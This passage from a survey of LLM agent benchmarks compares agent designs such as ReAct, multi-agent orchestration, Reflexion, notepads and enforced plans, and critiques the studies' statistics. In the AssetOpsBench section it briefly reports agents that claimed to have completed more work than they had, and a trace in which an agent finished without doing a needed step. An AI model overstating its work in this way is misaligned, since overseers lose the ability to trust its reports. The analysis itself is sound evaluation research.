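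The ranking on pass@1 is also less certain. GPT-6 Astra's 95% interval runs from 54.3% to 62.3%, which includes the scores of the two models just above it and of Kimi-K3 just below. On pass^20, however, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points, far more than chance would explain.

Most of the pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the biased estimate described earlier. With 20 trials per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved in every trial, which is 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals this share, so Li and colleagues seem to have calculated it differently from the others. GPT-6 Astra ranks second with either estimate.

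Thinkingbox also shows that using the same simulated customer for every agent doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 customer messages for consequential unsupported claims and for contradictions. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of the flags, so the exact rates are doubtful. But because the customer responds to what the agent writes, two designs that ask different questions could lead to different numbers of customer errors. Researchers comparing designs therefore need to check the customer's messages for each design.

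Thinkingbox compares models in a single harness, so its results don't show which agent design is best. The number of runs needed to compare designs on these tasks would depend heavily on the model. The published standard errors imply that *W* is about 0.04 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi-K3. If both designs were equally noisy, detecting a 2-point difference on these 507 tasks would take about 3 runs per design with GPT-6 Astra and 10 with Kimi-K3.

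## Business and industrial scenarios: AgentArch and AssetOpsBench

The designs compared on τ-bench all used a single agent. Two benchmarks from 2025 include designs that divide the work among several specialist agents. AgentArch covers office requests, and AssetOpsBench covers the maintenance of industrial equipment.

### Two office workflows and 18 configurations

*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested agents on two workflows designed at ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work. In the simpler workflow, an employee asks for time off. The agent counts the days, checks them against the employee's balance and the company's rules, and approves or rejects the request. Counting the days is part of the difficulty, for example when the leave includes February of a leap year. In the harder workflow, the agent handles customer requests, answering the simple ones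 itself and passing complex ones to a person. It has 31 tools, compared with 8 for time off. The tools return fixed mock data in which the useful facts are buried among error codes and other clutter.

Each configuration combines four choices:

- Orchestration: A single agent has all the tools, or an orchestrator assigns work to specialists, three for time off and nine for customer requests. The specialists can either ask each other for help directly or only go through the orchestrator. The second arrangement is called "isolated".
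- Agent style: The agents use function calling or ReAct in a text format.
- Memory: Agents see every earlier tool call and result, or only summaries.
- Thinking tool: Agents either have a tool for writing down thoughts, like the "think" tool in the τ-bench experiments, or do without one.

ReAct ran only with complete memory, so there are 18 configurations instead of 24. Bogavelli and colleagues tested each one with six models at temperature 0 and ran every request eight times. They describe 60 requests per workflow, but the published scores for customer requests look like percentages of 400 trials, which would mean 50 requests.

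A trial succeeds only if the agent calls every required tool, passes the right arguments and reaches the right final decision. The agent may make extra lookups but not extra changes to records. People wrote and checked the reference answers, so the score does not depend on a model's judgment.

The table shows each model's best score on time off, the configuration that produced it, and the model's average scores over all 18 configurations. All scores are in percent.

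| Model | Best, time off | Best configuration | Average, time off | Average, customer requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8 | Single agent, function calling | 48.2 | 16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5 | Isolated specialists, function calling | 49.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.1 | Isolated specialists, function calling | 38.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini | 56.7 | Single agent, function calling | 15.5 | 9.7 |
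| GPT-4o | 53.5 | Isolated specialists, function calling | 31.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 | Single agent, ReAct | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The highest score on customer requests was 35.3%, from Claude Sonnet 4 as a single agent with function calling. The best configuration varied by model and sometimes by workflow. For example, o3-mini handled the time-off workflow best as a single agent, but in that setup it solved at most 2.0% of the customer requests, compared with 22.3% when it used isolated specialists.

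The best of 18 scores is partly due to luck. If all 18 configurations had a true success rate of 70% on these 60 requests, the highest score would still be up to about 4 points too high on average. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether GPT-4.1 does better with summarized memory (70.8%) than with complete memory (68.1%), or which of the top three models is best. Much larger gaps, such as o3-mini's fall from 56.7% to 1.3% when it used ReAct under an orchestrator, are not due to chance.

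### ReAct worked for some models, but not under an orchestrator

Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that function calling generally beat ReAct and that no model did best with multi-agent ReAct. Data in their appendix can be used to compare agent styles more closely, in configurations that are otherwise the same. The table gives the percentage of time-off trials in which the agents called all the required tools, one of the three conditions for success. All these agents had complete memory.

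| Model | Single, no thinking tool: ReAct | Single, no thinking tool: function calling | Single, thinking tool: ReAct | Single, thinking tool: function calling | Isolated, thinking tool: ReAct | Isolated, thinking tool: function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 36.5 | 69.0 | 29.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 40.6 | 25.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.4 | 37.5 | 57.9 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 70.4 |
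| o3-mini | 4.2 | 56.0 | 9.2 | 56.9 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2 | 31.7 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 28.5 | 70.2 |

Among single agents without the thinking tool, ReAct did better than function calling with three models and worse with the other three. Function calling scored 3 points higher on average, but with only six models the 95% interval extends about 29 points to each side. GPT-4.1-mini also had a higher full success rate as a single agent with ReAct (41.5–51.2%) than with function calling (19.8–35.4%).

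The pattern is clearer with isolated specialists. Four of the six models called the right tools less than half as often with ReAct as with function calling, and the other two rarely called them with either. In the ReAct configurations, both the orchestrator and the specialists used ReAct, so a badly formatted reply could cause errors at either level. Bogavelli and colleagues suggest testing the two levels separately.

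The text format may explain much of ReAct's problems. AgentArch's prompt requires the model to write the "expected result" of each action, and its sample reply is a list with room for several actions. This encourages the model to guess results instead of waiting for them. The models also chose nonexistent tools or agents almost only with ReAct. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 36% with multi-agent ReAct on customer requests and zero in all its other configurations.

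The thinking tool gives a cleaner test of whether written thoughts help, because the agent can use function calling with or without it. In single agents with complete memory, adding the tool raised the share of time-off trials in which the agent used the right tools by 35 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, which ran with its built-in reasoning turned off. The gain was 14 points for GPT-4.1 and 1 point for o3-mini, the only model in the experiment that reasoned unprompted. On customer requests, the tool lowered the same measure by 7 to 8 points for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The thoughts seem to have helped mainly with counting days and comparing balances.

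### Right decisions without the required steps

On customer requests, GPT-4.1 reached the right final decision in 97–99% of trials with specialists and function calling, compared with 79–86% as a single agent. Yet it had its highest full success rate as a single agent. Bogavelli and colleagues recommend multi-agent systems when the decision matters more than the exact steps. But a decision such as whether to pass a request to a person has few possible values, so an agent can get it right even if it skips necessary work.

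With isolated specialist agents and function calling, GPT-4.1 omitted a required tool in about 70% of customer-request trials. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 70.0% of trials in all four such configurations, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 70.0% of trials in three of the four. This agreement suggests that the setup led different models to skip the same step on the same requests, perhaps because no specialist was clearly responsible for it. Fixing one handover might therefore change the ranking of the designs.

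*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing faults in cloud software, found a similar difference between the accuracy of agents' answers and the evidence they collected. On one of its systems, a planner with replanning identified the cause in 62% of cases and the coding harness OpenCode did so in 63%. But the planner collected complete supporting evidence in 50% of cases, compared with 71% for OpenCode.

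AgentArch's pass^8 figures need more caution. The highest is 6.34%, which Bogavelli and colleagues describe as the chance that all eight trials succeed. However, the published values match pass@1 raised to the eighth power (0.708 to the eighth power is 0.063). This calculation underestimates pass^8 unless every request is equally hard. With a pass@1 of 70.8%, the true pass^8 could be anywhere from 6.3% to 70.8%. On customer requests, the calculation gives almost zero even for the best agent, regardless of how consistent it was. A correct estimate requires the results of the eight trials for each request, which can't be recovered from the published averages.

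### AssetOpsBench: a coordinator that reacts and one that plans

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 maintenance tasks written at IBM Research. Most concern the cooling equipment of a real data center. The data include 2.3 million readings from four chillers and two air handling units, and about 4,200 maintenance records.

Four specialists do the detailed work. One fetches sensor data, one connects types of failure to sensors, one makes forecasts and detects anomalies, and one searches maintenance records. Each has its own loop and tools. Of the tasks, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several. The two main designs use the same specialists but coordinate them differently:

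- Agents-as-tools: A ReAct agent sends a written request to one specialist at a time and reads the reply before deciding what to do next. It can also open data files. A reviewer, which is another model call, checks whether the task is finished, and the agent has at most ten steps.
- Plan-execute: A planner divides the question into subtasks, and a reviewer checks the list. An orchestrator then assigns each subtask to a specialist, and a final model call combines the results. Nothing in this process revises the plan after execution begins.

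A judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the trials. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for models that ran in both designs. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) gives the rounded task-completion rates for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Measure | Agents-as-tools | Plan-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Task completed | 65 | 38 |
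| Llama 4 Maverick | Result correct | 60 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Clear and justified | 78 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Invented or irrelevant content | 11 | 47 |

The best model under plan-execute was Mistral Large, which completed 46.5% of the tasks. Each agent tried each task only once, but chance doesn't explain GPT-4.1's 27-point gap, because the standard error of the difference is about 6 points even if we ignore the pairing of tasks. With one trial per task, the experiment can't measure pass^k for *k* above 1, although Patel and colleagues recommend that measure for industrial work. The judge graded every trial five times, which measures the judge's consistency but not the agent's.

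Agents-as-tools generally took more steps than plan-execute but less time, so planning did not bring the speed its supporters expect. Patel and colleagues estimate that the agents-as-tools tasks cost $300 to run with GPT-4.1, at an average of 3,664 tokens per task. These figures imply a price of about $580 per million tokens, many times what OpenAI charged for the model, so the token count probably omits many of the tokens used.

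### One forecast under both designs

One task is to predict the energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the week of April 27, 2020. The correct answer is that no useful forecast is possible, because the chiller's power readings were zero from April 20 to 25 and it was evidently not running. The task and its answer come from the benchmark, but the steps below are invented to show how each design could handle it.

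With agents-as-tools:

1. The coordinator asks the sensor specialist which sensors Chiller 9 has, and chooses the one for power input.
2. It requests the readings for the previous week. The specialist returns the location of a file and the number of readings in it.
3. The coordinator opens the file and sees only zeros.
4. It writes a thought that the chiller appears to be off, skips the forecast and tells the user why.

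With plan-execute:

1. The planner lists three subtasks: find the power sensor, download its readings, and forecast the coming week.
2. The reviewer approves the list, which is reasonable for a chiller that is running.
3. The sensor specialist carries out the first two subtasks and returns the file's location.
4. The forecasting specialist applies its model to the file and predicts consumption close to zero.
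5. The final model call reports that forecast as the answer.

The second design has the necessary data by its third step, but no step checks whether a forecast still makes sense. The zeros stay in a file that only the forecasting specialist opens, and its job is to produce a forecast. The final call receives a plausible number but not the zeros that give reason to distrust it. A planner could avoid this by adding a step that checks the readings before the forecast, and the forecasting specialist might also notice the problem itself.

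A reactive coordinator can also miss the zeros if it never opens the file. *SPIN* (2026), a later paper on planning for these tasks, shows a trace in which the sensor specialist has to list the equipment at a site. The tool returns a count of six items and the location of a file that names them. The specialist finishes without opening the file, and the reviewer marks the task as accomplished.

Recovering from errors was a common difficulty for agents-as-tools in general. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read 881 agents-as-tools transcripts and describe failures that an existing list of 14 types did not cover. Of the 513 descriptions it produced, 31% concerned failed attempts to recover from an error and 24% concerned agents that claimed to have completed more than they had. The analysis did not include plan-execute transcripts, so it can't explain why plan-execute did worse.

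### Other explanations for the gap

The worked examples in the prompt mattered more than the choice of design. On 65 tasks that each needed one specialist, GPT-4.1 with agents-as-tools completed 80% with the examples and 34% without them. The much smaller Granite 3.3 8B fell from about 60% to 3% without the examples. If the examples suited one design better than the other, that alone could explain much of the 27-point gap between them.

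The reference answers may also favor the reactive design. In the expected response for another forecast of Chiller 9's energy use, the agent first runs into errors, then corrects its mistakes and trains a forecasting model. This reads like a description of one particular trial. The judge compares the whole transcript with this description, so a planner that produced the forecast without errors would match it less closely.

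Patel and colleagues checked the judge against four experts on 40 tasks. It agreed with them 75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge were wrong a quarter of the time regardless of the design, its errors would halve the apparent gap between designs, so the true gap would be larger than 27 points. Errors that depend on the design are more worrying, since a judge may rate a transcript higher because it contains written thoughts. Llama 4 Maverick also graded its own trials, but this matters more for comparing models than for comparing two designs that use the same model.

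In a revised edition of the paper, Patel and colleagues also tested a single ReAct agent with all the specialists' tools and examples in one prompt. With Llama 4 Maverick, its result was correct on only 28% of the tasks, compared with 60% for agents-as-tools and 44% for plan-execute. ReAct alone therefore does not explain why agents-as-tools did better than plan-execute. Dividing the work among specialists seems to have helped with either kind of coordinator, provided that the scores from the two editions are comparable. In AgentArch, by contrast, single agents with every tool often matched or beat specialists. AssetOpsBench's single agent had an especially long prompt, which Llama 4 Maverick may handle less well than newer models do.

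The revised paper includes newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only in a test of how closely their plans resemble reference plans in wording and meaning. The highest average was 0.620 out of 1, and GPT-5 scored 0.544. These scores do not show whether plan-execute has caught up, because a plan can differ from the reference and work just as well. A competition built on the benchmark does not show this either, because its tasks used plan-and-execute workflows, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026).

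Changing how agents reach the data can also raise scores. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the benchmark's records into a graph database made by their own company and had GPT-4 write database queries. This system solved 82–83% of 139 tasks, compared with 65% for agents-as-tools. They conclude that the data layer matters more than how agents are coordinated, but their gain of about 17 points is smaller than the 27-point gap between designs that they cite for GPT-4.1. Their system also replaced the coordinator's loop with a single query and at most one retry, so the gain reflects changes to both the data layer and the design. It solved only 40% of the tasks that needed several specialists, mostly because a database query cannot run a forecasting model.

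## Reflection and memory added to ReAct: ReliabilityBench and a study of task length

The agents in the earlier comparisons started each attempt with no memory of previous ones. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed an agent that writes a critique of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again.

```
notes = empty
repeat at most T times:
    attempt = react(task, notes) in a fresh environment
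    if evaluator(attempt) is "success": stop
    notes = notes + critique(task, attempt, notes)
    keep only the latest notes
```

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its critique, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

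With a GPT-3 model, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts. The ReAct baseline also got repeated attempts, but without critiques, and it stopped improving after six or seven. Reflexion finished about 22 points ahead, so the critiques helped beyond the effect of retrying. However, each attempt replays the same game, so a note about where the lamp is can help in ways it wouldn't on a new task.

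Reflexion also needs an evaluator that can recognize failure. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which a deployed agent can't do. With this evaluator, GPT-4 went from 39 to 51 correct answers out of 100. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with critiques and tests it had written itself. Critiques without tests lowered the score to 52%, and tests without critiques left it at 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the results suggest that critiques can lower accuracy when the agent can't check its first answer. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving.

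### Why Reflexion's attempts are not independent trials

Reflexion makes a second attempt only if the first fails, and the second attempt starts with notes about that failure. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *a* and the second, after a failure, with probability *b*, the chance of success within two attempts is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 for some task. At least one of two independent attempts would then succeed 75% of the time. If the critique raises *b* to 0.7, Reflexion succeeds 85% of the time. That is 35 percentage points more than a single ReAct attempt, but 25 of those points come from the retry rather than the critique.

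*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses Reflexion as a baseline and counts it as successful if either of two linked attempts succeeds. The fair comparison for that score is ReAct's pass@2, not its pass@1.

### Reworded tasks and failing tools

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, compared ReAct with a Reflexion agent on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. The grader checks the final state of the records. The experiment had three axes:

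- Repetition: Each agent tried every version of a task twice.
- Wording: Tasks had their original wording, a light rewording with synonyms and different date formats, or a heavier one that also added irrelevant details and corrections.
- Tool faults: Tools either worked normally or failed on about 17.5% of calls. Half of the faults were timeouts and rate limits. The rest were incomplete, outdated or differently formatted data.

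Gupta combines the axes in a "reliability surface", *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which is pass^k at wording level ε and fault level λ. The main experiment ran 480 trials with each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Another 320 trials tested individual types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280. The success rates and combined scores in the table are for Gemini.

| Measure | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
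| Success with original wording | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Success with heavier rewording | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Fall in success when tools fail | 7.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Recoveries from explicit tool errors | 38 of 47 | 35 of 52 |
| Extra tool calls after a fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Combined score over the three axes | 0.900 | 0.875 |

Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust. ReAct leads in every row, but the first two gaps are one and three trials out of 80. Chance would produce a recovery-rate gap this large more than one time in ten, even if every error were independent. The rows also share many of the same trials, so they aren't independent evidence. The paper doesn't report pass^2 separately for each design, so the combined score is the only comparison that includes repetition.

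Rewording had a clearer effect than the choice of design. Across both designs, heavier rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. Faults seem to have reduced success less, at least in the separate test of fault types, where agents succeeded in 96.25% of trials with mixed faults, 98.75% with timeouts alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone.

A simple loop might handle faults better because the right response to a timeout is usually to repeat the call, while a critique may lead the agent to abandon a sound approach. Each extra call also adds another chance of a fault. If 17.5% of calls fault, the chance of having no faults is 38% over five calls and 26% over seven.

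Reflection should be more useful when a fault persists. If a tool has renamed a field, a note about the new name helps with every later call. But neither design has much protection against a wrong result that looks right. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Reflex* that the critique comes from the same model that failed, so it rarely contradicts such a result.

Gupta's faults are synthetic and affect calls at random, whereas a real outage can block one tool for a whole trial. The overall fault rate is not extreme, though. Dong and colleagues logged 177,700 tool results on nine public benchmarks, and 24,510 of them (14%) were errors.

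Much stronger models have since replaced both models Gupta used, but the problem may persist. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. One of their measures, fault robustness, is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1.

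### Success on longer tasks

ReliabilityBench's tasks take only a few tool calls. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how success changes with task length, using 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 to 120 minutes (long) and more than 120 minutes (very long). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with ReAct and three times with ReAct plus a notepad, which gave 23,392 completed trials.

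With ReAct, the average success rate was about 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium, 50% on long and 52% on very long ones. The table shows success rates for six of the models, in percent. The last column is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power, a prediction explained below.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Long, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 75 |
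| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 78 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 81 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 55.6 | 30 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 8 |

Khanal and colleagues also give partial credit. Their graceful degradation score is

GDS = sum of the weights of the subtasks completed correctly

where a task's weights add up to 1. From short to very long tasks, the average GDS fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of the same length. Human time is therefore a poor guide to how many steps an agent has to get right.

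Some of the decline may come from the harness's limit of 120,000 input tokens per trial. If this limit applies to the total across all calls, a loop that resends its history with every call could reach it before finishing a long task.

Another measure, the variance amplification factor, is

VAF = variance of success across longer tasks / variance across shorter tasks

The four strongest models had VAFs of 2.4 to 2.6 and the weakest had 0.26, so Khanal and colleagues call a high VAF a sign of capability. But most of this pattern follows from the average success rates, because pass-or-fail results vary most when success is near 50%. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 93.9% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones, which alone would raise the variance by a factor of 2.4, close to its reported VAF of 2.6.

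VAF also compares tasks with each other, so it doesn't measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the observed success rate on a task. It equals 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Khanal and colleagues ran each task three times but did not tabulate pass^3, so their paper doesn't show directly how consistency changes with task length.

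They also report that strong models "melt down" more often, in up to 19% of DeepSeek V3's very long trials. Their detector calculates the entropy of the last five tool calls, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of calls to tool *i*. It flags a meltdown when *H* rises above 1.711, which requires at least four different tools in five calls. The detector misses the most familiar kind of breakdown, in which an agent keeps repeating one call, because the entropy is then zero. It may also flag agents that simply use a wide range of tools.

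### Does success fall faster than length predicts?

Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability *s*, and a single failure ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *s*^*n*, so doubling its length squares the success rate. With *s* = 0.98, the success rate is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length at which success falls to 50%, which is ln 0.5/ln *s*. This is 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length.

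Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than this, but eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, so the prediction for long tasks is the fourth power of a model's short-task success rate. Their evidence is Mistral Nemo's medium score and Qwen3 30B's long score, which are both well below the prediction. Measured by the time humans need, every long task is at least six times as long as any short one, and all ten models did better than the sixth power of their short-task rates.

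Their theoretical argument, that success is rarer because errors cluster, is backwards. The chance that two steps both succeed is *s*² plus the covariance between them, so positive correlation raises it. If errors always occurred together, a 50-step task would succeed as often as a single step, 98% of the time.

A slow decline doesn't show that agents become steadier as they work, either. If half the tasks have *s* = 0.99 and half have *s* = 0.97, the easier tasks keep average success at 50 steps at 41% instead of 36%, although no task's failure rate changes.

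This problem has made data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task an agent can complete, harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fitted METR's results fairly well. A constant rate predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis seemed to show failure rates falling during a task.

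Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves used in these analyses can't establish that failure rates fall, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even when failure rates are constant or rising. Repeated runs help by showing how much tasks differ. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence of falling failure rates and suggested rising ones for some leading models. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length for a single run.

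The reanalysis assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B, which calculated a chain of numbers, each from the one before. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. A later experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 points.

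Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, and edited the history to contain more wrong answers. Accuracy on later turns fell as the share of errors grew. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

These experiments didn't use tools, but *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested ReAct agents that had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 4 links, 87% of the time with 8 and 13% with 16. A constant failure rate per link would have given about 75% with 16. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 early in long trials to 0.44 later. That is weaker evidence of a rising failure rate, because one early error can make every later answer wrong.

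### A notepad that did not help

In Khanal and colleagues' second harness, the ReAct agent can save notes in a notepad, and every later prompt includes them. On long and very long tasks, none of the ten models earned more partial credit with the notepad. The average GDS fell by 0.05, with the largest losses for Kimi K2.5 (0.14) and Mistral Small 3.2 (0.13). If we treat the ten models as a sample of similar models, the 95% interval for the average loss is about 0.02 to 0.09.

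The notepad requires extra calls and makes every prompt longer. Zhao's results suggest that even a little extra text can make steps harder, although that experiment used lists the model needed, not notes it had written. The notepad also could add little here because the agent already received its conversation history. Notes might be more useful in a harness that deletes old context, or when they carry lessons from one attempt to the next, as in Reflexion.

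Khanal and colleagues tested only this kind of memory, and both of their harnesses are ReAct loops. They turned off extended reasoning in the two Qwen3 models, and none of the ten models is among the strongest available now. A notepad may reduce performance less in a model that manages long histories better, but such a model may also need it less.

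## Plans as advice and plans as control flow: a four-benchmark study

A plan can be extra text in a ReAct loop's prompt, like the notepad that Khanal and colleagues tested. BOLAA's PlanReAct agents received their plans this way, whereas the planner in AssetOpsBench chose which specialist acted next. Those experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which use works better. In September 2026, Oota and colleagues tested both uses with the same models and tools.

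They compared three conditions:

- ReAct: a plain loop.
- ReAct with a plan: The model chooses a type of plan and writes it, and the harness adds it to the prompt of the same loop.
- Enforced structure: The harness carries out the plan as a fixed plan (called "predefined"), with replanning after each step ("sequential"), as a hierarchy of up to three levels, or as a search over up to four plans.

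The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, all with built-in reasoning turned on for the tasks themselves. The tasks were 134 ALFWorld games, 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 1,341 Mind2Web tasks and 204 WebArena tasks. Mind2Web and WebArena test whether an agent can use websites, and a Mind2Web task counts as solved only if every step is right. Oota and colleagues generally ran each condition three times, with a different random seed each time.

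The enforced structures leave the model some freedom. In ALFWorld, the prompt for carrying out a predefined plan describes each subtask as a hint and tells the model to ignore it if the task needs something else. The harness controls when each subtask begins and ends, but the model can depart from what the subtask describes.

### How often ReAct kept to its plan

Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based checker that matches each step of a plan to the agent's actions. A trial passes if every step that can be checked has a match and the matches come in the planned order. The agent can take extra actions in between, so it can still pass if it visits two countertops before it finds a mug.

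ReAct followed its plan in about 22–45% of trials on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench. On WebArena, where plans averaged fewer than four steps, the rate was 66–69%. The table shows the percentage of trials that passed for two types of plan, with the average number of steps in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Model | Sequential plans | Hierarchical plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 30.5 (5.3) | 11.4 (9.5) |
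| ALFWorld | Qwen | 30.5 (5.0) | 4.6 (9.1) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 49.4 (4.3) | 0.8 (10.0) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 56.6 (4.1) | 14.5 (9.8) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 51.0 (3.6) | 17.3 (6.6) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 69.8 (2.8) | 22.6 (6.1) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 23.0 (4.6) | 17.3 (11.0) |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 21.4 (4.7) | 14.5 (8.6) |

DeepSeek rarely chose hierarchical plans on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, so those two rates are especially rough.

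On ALFWorld, the pass rate fell from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for six or seven, and to almost zero for longer ones. Part of this decline occurs because a plan passes only if every step matches. If each step had matched independently at the rate implied by the shorter plans, about 23–36% of the six- and seven-step plans would have passed. The actual rates were lower, perhaps because tasks with longer plans are harder or because the plan has less influence as the history grows.

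The exact rates depend on a judgment that people also find difficult. Two annotators checked 100 ALFWorld trials and agreed on 71 of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The checker's agreement with each annotator was similarly low, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

Departing from a plan is also sometimes right. If the plan begins with a search of the fridge and the tomato is on the countertop, a good agent skips the fridge. The enforced structures can't serve as a comparison, because Oota and colleagues did not run the checker on them. They treated the structure as preserved because the harness dispatches the steps in order.

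### Success rates for six designs

The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved under each design.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | ReAct with a plan | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
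| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
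| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Adding a plan to ReAct's prompt made almost no difference overall. It raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, for an average gain of 0.7 percentage points. Enforcing a structure often made a large difference. For example, DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 44% with ReAct to 92% with search. This gap is about ten times its standard error, even when the calculation ignores the pairing of tasks.

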